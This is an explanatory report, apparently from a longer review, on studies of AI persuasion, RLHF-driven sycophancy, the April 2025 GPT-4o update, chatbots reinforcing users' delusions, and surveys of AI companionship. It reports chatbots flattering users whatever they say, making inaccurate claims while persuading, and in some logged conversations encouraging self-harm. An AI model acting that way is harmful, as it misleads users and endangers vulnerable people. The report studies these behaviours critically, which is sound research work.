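The AI lost its advantage and did only as well as the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

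This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers changed the AI's output themselves and randomly assigned people to it. It still can't separate the effect of making fewer claims from the effect of writing less text or writing more slowly.

In a separate experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a UK firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a control group that had an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

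The AI did about three times as well, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The fundraising participants received another pound about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

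The contest format also favored the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers normally meet people in person, and earlier field experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations can durably change political attitudes. If the AI's advantage comes from writing quickly, it may be smaller in a spoken conversation. It may also be smaller when the human persuader is someone's sister or doctor. The experiments show that AI can beat experts at typed arguments with strangers, and a growing share of political argument takes place in text.

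### Choosing between candidates

People may hold stronger opinions about who should be president than about housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can also change people's preferences between candidates. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

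The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as one of the researchers told Science in Poland. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate came to prefer that candidate slightly more after the conversation.

David Rand, another member of the team, told Scientific American that the effect was "not huge" but much bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. It was roughly four times the effect of traditional ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to the study. Some of the effect remained a month later.

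An ad takes seconds and reaches people who never asked to see it, which makes the comparison with ads less impressive. A campaign would gain more from ads than from chats if it could show an ad to more than four times as many people as it could persuade to chat.

The effect was nearly three times as large among more than 1,500 voters in Canada, in the week before the federal election of April 2025. It fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from referring to facts. Facts and evidence were also the most effective approach in the British experiments.

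The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. They also rated their preference on a scale, and most Trump voters who moved four points toward Harris would still have voted for Trump.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A chatbot that persuades people with facts might leave them better informed, depending on how many of those facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

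Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the chatbot made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was fewer than six claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

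The false claims do not seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either.

It seems more likely that a chatbot made to produce a lot of evidence includes some that is weak or invented. Developers might therefore be able to make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive, but someone who cares only about winning votes would have little reason to pay for the extra checking.

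Listeners don't supply that reason either. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when a larger share of the claims was false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone in a chat can't work out by reasoning how many nurses a hospital employs, whereas the puzzle-solvers who followed a chatbot's wrong answers could have worked out the right ones.

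People also hear misleading claims from human campaigners, so a fair comparison would be between the chatbot and whatever it replaces. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

Telling a model to be truthful may not prevent errors. Nature Asia quotes a commentary on the election experiments in which Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model has more information about one side's record than the other's, its errors will not fall equally on both.

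### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Among people who discussed their theory with the AI, belief in it fell by about 20% (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale), and the effect was still there two months later.

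In 2026, Science published an expression of concern about the paper behind these numbers. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had screened participants differently from how they described, and an error in merging files had added rows that did not belong in the public data.

Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, and the reduction in their belief is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The basic finding therefore looks sound.

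The original team might have had an easy task, since the internet is full of rebuttals of old theories about UFOs or the Illuminati. Researchers including Rand therefore tested a chatbot on new conspiracy theories in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot reduced belief in these theories too, even though investigators still knew little. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that conversations with AI also reduced belief in theories rooted in centuries of prejudice.

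In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a person, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on trusting a machine to be neutral. *Just the facts* varied other features of the conversation in eight ways, and the effect remained in most cases.

However, most participants still believed the conspiracy theory after talking to the chatbot, as Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies such theories, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He thinks the psychological needs behind these beliefs remain.

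The technique can also persuade people of false claims, because whoever writes the chatbot's instructions decides what it argues for. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Costello and others in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

### From the laboratory to society

Participants in the experiments described here had agreed to take part, and most were paid online workers. In ordinary life, a campaign's chatbot has to compete with work, children and television, and people with no interest in politics can ignore it. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing any of their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. They probably found the conversations interesting, but they had already set aside time for a survey.

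Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. A campaign may therefore gain more by reaching additional voters than by improving its arguments.

People may also discount a chatbot that they think is partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that just labeling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

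Rival persuaders could also cancel each other out. In the US election experiment, each voter talked to only one of two chatbots, which moved voters in opposite directions. A voter who talked to both might have ended up roughly where she started, although the experiment did not test this. The effects would cancel out only if both sides had equally good systems and reached the same people. A large company arguing against a residents' group could have a better system and more money to spread its message.

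Even if opposing campaigns have equal access to chatbots, a developer that rents to both has no rival. It can decide which positions the chatbots will argue for and how well. This is one way AI persuasion could contribute to control over a whole culture.

Daily chatbot use considerably weakens the argument from attention. About a quarter of US adults use a chatbot every day and 13% use one for news, according to the Pew survey. Someone who asks a chatbot which party's tax plan would leave her better off is already listening, without any campaign having paid to reach her.

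Most everyday chatbots are not instructed to persuade their users, so the effects above would overstate their influence. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which talking to a chatbot shifted people's political views, including one in which the chatbot had not been told to persuade. A slight bias in a system with a billion weekly users could reach more people than any campaign, and those users might never hear the other side.

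Some evidence comes from the field, but it mostly concerns whether AI persuasion is used, not whether it works. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, which shows that some organisations think the technique is worth paying for. Researchers could test whether it works by randomly assigning real voters to receive such messages, then measuring turnout or responses to surveys that appear unrelated to the messages. The donation experiment measured real behaviour, but the donors were survey participants spending a bonus.

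It is also unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation has a lasting effect of two points and these effects accumulate, a year of daily use could change someone's politics. The overall change may be very small if people's views stop shifting after the first few arguments, or if they hear a different view from a friend.

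## Flattery and false beliefs

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief just by agreeing with the person who holds it. Preference training can make a model sycophantic even if nobody instructs it to agree with users.

### How approval becomes agreement

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and another corrects the user. If raters pick the agreeable answer 73% of the time, the model that predicts their picks will score it about one point higher than the correction.

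In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how such a lead makes a model agree more often after training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of preference training.) In their simplified account, training multiplies the probability that the model originally gave each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If the model agreed 30% of the time before preference training, a one-point lead for agreeing raises this to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2.

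A modest preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. But the result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With β at 1, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time afterwards.

Raters who reward agreement teach the model to agree with whatever the user believes, rather than to favour any one opinion. It may tell one parent that a strict bedtime is essential and another that it is pointless.

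Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available scoring models. The agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so the same training can also make a model more honest.

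Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. They propose subtracting points from answers that agree with false claims, which requires a reliable way to detect such answers.

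### A quarrel, turn by turn

Imagine that Tom's sister is angry because he did not help her move house. He tells a chatbot that he was exhausted all week and asks whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot replies that he had every right to rest and that his sister should respect his limits. It has only his account, and it doesn't ask what she was expecting.

In his second message, Tom mentions that he had promised to help and cancelled that morning. His sister had no time to find anyone else, so a good adviser would now change the verdict, but the chatbot praises him for being open about his needs. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, and the first reply would have been fair if Tom had been in hospital. This chatbot is sycophantic because it takes his side whatever he tells it.

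Tom then asks for a message to send his sister. The chatbot drafts three polite sentences about boundaries, without an apology. He sends them and clicks the thumbs-up button. The rating reflects his opinion of the message but not hers. If the developer trains on such ratings, the next version will be slightly more likely to answer this way.

A week later, Tom comes back and begins by writing that his sister doesn't respect his boundaries. He now states the chatbot's suggestion as fact, and the chatbot builds on it.

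Tom might well have given a thumbs-down to a more honest reply to his second message, for example that he had good reason to be tired but had left her stranded, and could offer to help her unpack.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The team used another language model to judge whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

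| What the models answered | Affirmed by humans | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature | no comparison | 47% |

In one case, someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. In a popular reply quoted by Fortune (2026), another person explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home.

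Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because a 49% increase on the human rate of 39% would give only 58%, which is 19 points higher, whereas The Decoder reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

The rates also leave out answers that neither affirmed nor rejected the user's action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% does not mean that users were told they were right almost every time they asked. The Reddit rate is 0% because the team chose posts on which the community had blamed the author. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead of those of Reddit commenters, who may be harsher than most people.

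### Apologies and trust

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers made one version of the chatbot sycophantic, so that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

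People who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, half of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

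People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also trusted its ability and integrity more, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". People trusted replies labelled as AI-written less than the same replies labelled as human-written, but the replies influenced them just as much.

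Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect arose partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In Tom's case, a single question about his sister's plans might have changed the conversation.

The non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to test. Being less willing to apologise also doesn't necessarily show worse judgement, because some participants who discussed real conflicts may have had nothing to apologise for.

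The word "dependence" in the paper's title overstates the evidence. People said they would use the chatbot again, but the researchers did not test whether anyone functioned worse or felt distressed without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented one case in which its own training made a model more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version flattered users excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

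According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. These users were rating replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most bias.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it because of the users' response. Participants in Cheng's experiments also preferred sycophantic replies, so asking users which version they like is a poor way to catch sycophancy.

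By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to hold back models with behavioural problems even when users seemed to like them.

OpenAI corrected the fault within days, but the flattery was so blatant that people complained in public. A milder version might have stayed in place. The account of the causes also comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment.

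### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

The standard American manual of psychiatry defines a delusion as a belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. In the past two years, journalists and lawyers have described people whose delusions grew during long exchanges with a chatbot. Some of these people later entered a psychiatric hospital, died by suicide or committed an act of violence.

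Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who had reported psychological harm. The users or their families supplied the messages, which came mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Many of the users belonged to a support group. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as schemes for faster-than-light travel. About half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient, and one user tried to found a church.

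A language model labelled the messages. On a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. In more than a third of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one person that his insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were labelled sycophantic, but the category is broad and includes summaries of what the user has just said, which a good listener also offers.

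Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Doctors have reported cases too. Moore and colleagues cite Pierre and colleagues' detailed case study of one person, and a review of psychiatrists' notes in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

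For the scale of the problem, the main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first figure comes to about 560,000 people and each of the others to 1.2 million. The groups can overlap.

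Such small percentages are hard to measure, because even a good detector raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. If 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 would report 700 cases, or 0.07%. More than 40% of those cases would be mistakes, and the detector would have missed 100 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

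### What the cases can't show about cause

OpenAI's figures include anyone who shows signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. Some people may have already been ill when they turned to ChatGPT, so selection effects are likely.

The chat logs have the same limitation. A woman entering a manic episode may sleep less, write more and open a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. Her log would show delusions alongside heavy use, even though the illness came first. The chatbot might still have prolonged the episode or made it worse by agreeing with her. The logs can show that it agreed, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. And because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, the logs can't show how often long conversations end in harm.

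Experiments support part of the explanation. Agreement from a chatbot made Cheng's participants surer that they were right, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that argued back weakened belief in conspiracy theories. But feeling more justified in a quarrel is very different from psychosis, and researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional. A developer could instead randomly give some users a version that challenges unfounded beliefs sooner and compare how the two groups fare.

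### Whether the problem is shrinking

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from real conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. After each user message, the tested model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. OpenAI and Google supported the work.

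| Source of the replies | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 16% |

The original replies score badly partly because the team picked conversations that had gone wrong, so it is fairer to compare the retested models with each other. GPT-5.4 supports delusions much less often than its predecessors, but its sycophancy has only returned to the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before GPT-4o.

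Other companies' models don't show a steady improvement either. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64% of its replies and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a personal bond in 27% of its replies, compared with 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All these models have successors, so the scores may be out of date.

OpenAI says it updated GPT-5 in 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs and to encourage contact with other people, and it added reminders to take breaks. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The company's automated test on conversations related to psychosis and similar conditions showed a larger gain, with acceptable answers rising from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for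 the updated one. These tests measure whether the model follows OpenAI's own guidelines, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's models have improved at handling delusions, but not that flattery has declined across the industry. Long conversations remain a weak point. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time. This rose to 41% when Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the test conversations. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it tested an earlier model on different conversations.

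DelusionEval also leaves out the memory features that let a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. A chatbot that has stored a user's theory for months may therefore behave worse than the same model does in the test.

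## How many people have AI friends or partners

A chatbot that takes its user's side and remembers past conversations can come to feel like a friend. Estimates of how many people have an AI friend or partner range from 1% to more than half. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, from the Institute for Family Studies, found that 1% of Americans under 40 said they already had an AI friend. Vantage Point Counseling, a counselling practice, reported that 54% of US adults had had some form of relationship with an AI system. These two surveys measured different things, as did most of the surveys with results between theirs.

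### Trying it once and keeping it up

The survey covering the most countries was published in November 2026. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that 33% had at some point used AI as company or as a friend, which includes people who did so only once. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the same 33% less precisely, as having an AI companion. The 33% is the median of the 16 national figures, not the share of all respondents. In the United States the figure was 26%, according to the Arabic-language news site Khaberni.

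The share of people who have ever tried an AI companion can keep rising even if nobody sticks with one. If a different 1% of a country's adults tried one each month and gave it up after four weeks, 24% would have tried one after two years, but only 1% would be using one in any given month.

Headlines often don't distinguish between teenagers who have tried an AI companion and those who use one regularly. The figure in The Christian Post's *72 percent of teens are using AI companions as advocates raise concern* comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of American teenagers, and is the share who had used one at least once. A little over half used them regularly, and about half saw them as tools rather than friends, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială, mai aproape de adolescenți*. About a third had used them for social interaction and relationships,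 which included everything from practising conversation to romance.

Small changes in wording also affect the figures. In Verasight's *A third have told an AI something* (2025), the same 353 Americans answered several questions about the previous 30 days. Of these, 32% had confided something to an AI that they had not told the people close to them, 20% had chatted with one "just to keep it company", 11% had described an AI as a friend or partner when talking to others, and 3% had bought or subscribed to a companion product. Any of these figures could be reported in a headline about AI companions. With so few respondents, each could be off by several percentage points.

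### Friends, lovers and ordinary chatbots

Fewer people report AI romance than AI friendship. Gallup also surveyed nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 for the Walton Family Foundation and Harvard Business Review. According to EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*, 23% had used AI as a friend and 10% saw it as a romantic partner. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) describes the same 10% as people who interact with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month, which someone could do as a game without thinking of the chatbot as a partner. *Secret Soulmates* also reports that 15% of young adults who already have a human partner regularly use romantic chatbots.

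Flirting with AI is an even looser measure of AI relationships. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* is based on an online survey of 2,000 adults in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend?* gives the exact share as 11%. It also reports a survey of about 2,600 adults by the French pollster Ifop, in which 8% had had erotic conversations with AI and 6% romantic ones.

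A German study in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* asked 2,658 adults about the previous 12 months. In that time, 33.6% of the younger adults had flirted with an AI, played out erotic scenes with one or had a virtual relationship, compared with 5.9% of the middle-aged and 2.4% of the older adults. These figures include people who flirted with an AI only once as well as people with a steady virtual partner. Because the rates fall steeply with age, a survey of people under 30 will give a much higher figure than a survey of all adults.

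Pollsters also disagree about which products to count. Common Sense Media had in mind apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which offer virtual friends and confidants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) covers people who use any large language model, including ChatGPT, for emotional or social purposes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which Rainie directs at Elon University, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with such models.

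This wider definition includes people who would never download a companion app, but also many who mainly want advice. Two-thirds of the group had asked about health and lifestyle, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Results for this group are easy to misquote as results for all adults online. The group is 27% of adults online, so the 30% of it who said they had explored legal matters with a chatbot are about 8% of the total.

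Romantic and erotic companion apps have had more than 165 million downloads since late 2022 and earned over $427 million, according to Appfigures data reported by IBTimes UK. These figures don't establish how many people have AI partners. One person may install several apps, and revenue of about $2.60 per download suggests that most people who install them pay little or nothing.

### Who answers and who pays

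Most of these surveys rely on people who volunteered to answer questions online, often for a small reward. The Gallup study used non-random online samples in 14 of its 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In the other two, Kenya and South Africa, interviewers met a nationally representative sample face to face. Pollsters can adjust an online sample to match the population's age, sex and region. But people who often take online surveys may also be more likely to try a chatbot than others of the same age, sex and region, and the adjustment won't remove that difference.

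The survey by Vantage Point, a counselling practice, is a weak source. Vantage Point questioned 1,012 US adults and reported that 28.16% had had at least one "intimate or romantic relationship" with AI, according to the Florida television station WFTV. The two decimal places are meaningless, because even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. Alexa and Siri, the voice assistants that people use to set timers and play music, were among the five systems with which respondents most often reported a relationship of some kind. Vantage Point also sells counselling, and one of its counsellors used the results to warn about AI romance.

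The 28% figure also fits badly with the other surveys. Gallup found romantic use among 10% of Americans aged 18 to 28. For 28% of all adults to have had an AI romance, older people would need to have them far more often than the young, but the German and Talker surveys both found the opposite. Romances that have ended could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Other sponsors also have interests. The Institute for Family Studies exists to strengthen marriage, and the Pinterest Impact Fund supported the Gallup study. A sponsor's interests can affect which result goes into the headline, but they don't make the result wrong, and the institute published the lowest figure of all.

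### The main surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab | 15,925 people aged 15–22, 16 countries | Ever used AI as company or a friend | May–August 2026 | 33% (median country) |
| Gallup for the Walton Family Foundation | Nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18–28 | Used AI as a friend; as a romantic partner | 2026 | 23%; 10% |
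| YouGov | US adults | Ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot | Published July 2026 | 10% (18% under 30) |
| Pew | 5,119 US adults | Use chatbots for companionship | February 2026 | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,268 US adults online | Social interactions with a language model | May 2026 | 27% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | Published 2025 | 72% |
| Talker Research | 2,000 US adults online | Ever had a flirty or romantic chat with AI | July 2026 | 11% |
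| Ifop | About 2,600 French adults | Erotic chats; romantic chats | Not given by IBTimes UK | 8%; 6% |
| German study | 2,658 adults | Flirting, erotic role play or virtual relationship in the past year | Published 2026 | 33.6% of younger, 2.4% of older adults |
| Vantage Point | 1,012 US adults | Ever had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI | Reported 2026 | 28% |

Surveys of young Americans agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In surveys of ages 15 to 22 and 18 to 28, about a quarter had used AI as a friend at some point. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* puts the share with an AI friendship at 18%, though this may include friendships that have ended, since the headline uses "have had" and the text uses "have". These samples may share a bias towards people who spend a lot of time online. But Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional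 support* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, also found that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support or advice from chatbots.

Among adults of all ages, Pew found that 4% use chatbots for companionship, while YouGov found that 10% have an ongoing friendship with one. This gap is harder to explain, because friendship sounds like the stronger claim. Some people may call a chatbot a friend because it helps them every day, but not think they use it for company. Careless answers could also contribute to the gap.

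### How careless answers inflate rare behaviour

Suppose that 5% of adults have an AI partner, and that 4% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question about this without reading it. Half of those careless respondents, or 2% of the sample, will click yes by chance. The 96% who read the question answer truthfully, and 5% of them say yes, which adds 4.8% and brings the survey's estimate to 6.8%.

If the true share is *p* and a share *c* of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, the survey reports (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*/2. When 4% answer at random, a true 1% becomes almost 3%, but a true 49% barely changes. This is why a survey can measure chatbot use well and AI romance badly. The error is smaller if the question has five options and only one means yes, because only a fifth of the random answers count as yes. A true 5% would then become 5.6%.

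The problem is worse for follow-up questions. In the yes-or-no example, about 28% of the people who report an AI partner don't have one, but the pollster still asks them whether they love it or hide it from their spouse. Researchers can reduce the problem by including a question with an obvious right answer and excluding anyone who gets it wrong.

Embarrassment lowers the reported figure. If two in five people with an AI partner deny it, the survey in the example reports 4.9%, which is close to the truth only because the two errors roughly cancel. Random clicking can't easily explain the whole gap between Pew and YouGov. For a true 4% to show up as 10%, about 13% of YouGov's respondents would have had to answer a yes-or-no question at random.

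### Friends and loneliness in the Gallup study

In the median country of the Gallup study, 93% of young people had at least one close friend they saw mostly in person. The median for having used AI for company was 33%. In a country with both figures, at most 7 of every 33 young people who had used AI for company could lack such a friend, so at least 26, or nearly four in five, must have had one.

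People who already lived much of their lives online were more likely to use AI for company. Half of the daily AI users had used it as company or a friend, compared with 24% of those who used AI less often, according to Khaberni. So had 42% of people with a close friend they knew only online, compared with 26% of those without one. Forty-five percent of Australian users called the experience high-quality, compared with 12% of Polish users, though some of that difference may come from how people in the two countries use rating scales.

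Young people who used AI for company were also lonelier. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of reporting high loneliness were about 70% higher in this group. If 25% of otherwise similar non-users were very lonely, that would mean about 36% of users. (The 25% is an assumption, but it is within the range in the study. High loneliness fell from 32% among those with the weakest in-person friendships to 21% among those with the strongest.)

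The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they acknowledge that this link could be a selection effect. David Bickham, research director of the Digital Wellness Lab, told Wired that he does not regard AI companionship as a deficit, according to Infobae. In his view, these young people are growing up with AI, and the more they use it, the more they engage with its social side. He also said that lonely young people seek connection in chatbots.

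### Why conversation logs show so little companionship

About 2% of the messages in Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT logs are personal, which could be true even if 10% of adults have a chatbot friend. For example, 100 users might each send ten messages a day. Ten of them might regard the chatbot as a friend and each send it two personal messages and eight about recipes, work or the weather, while the other 90 send no personal messages. In a survey, 10% of users would report having an AI friend, but only 20 of the 1,000 messages in the logs, or 2%, would be personal.

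Friendship is also hard to detect from the topic of a message. A widower who asks his chatbot every morning what to cook may think of it as company, but a program that sorts messages by topic would label his as cooking. Counting messages can also overstate how many people have AI partners, since one person who sends 200 romantic messages a day adds as many to the total as 200 people who send one each.

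Estimates of how people use ChatGPT depend heavily on whose conversations are in the logs. The Institute for Family Studies cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role play was the second most common use, after creative writing. That analysis appears to have used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people given free, anonymous access to the model. Anonymous access may attract people who would not type the same things into an account under their own name. Chatterji and colleagues had a much broader sample of ordinary accounts, so their figures are a better guide to how people use ChatGPT.

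### Whether the numbers are rising

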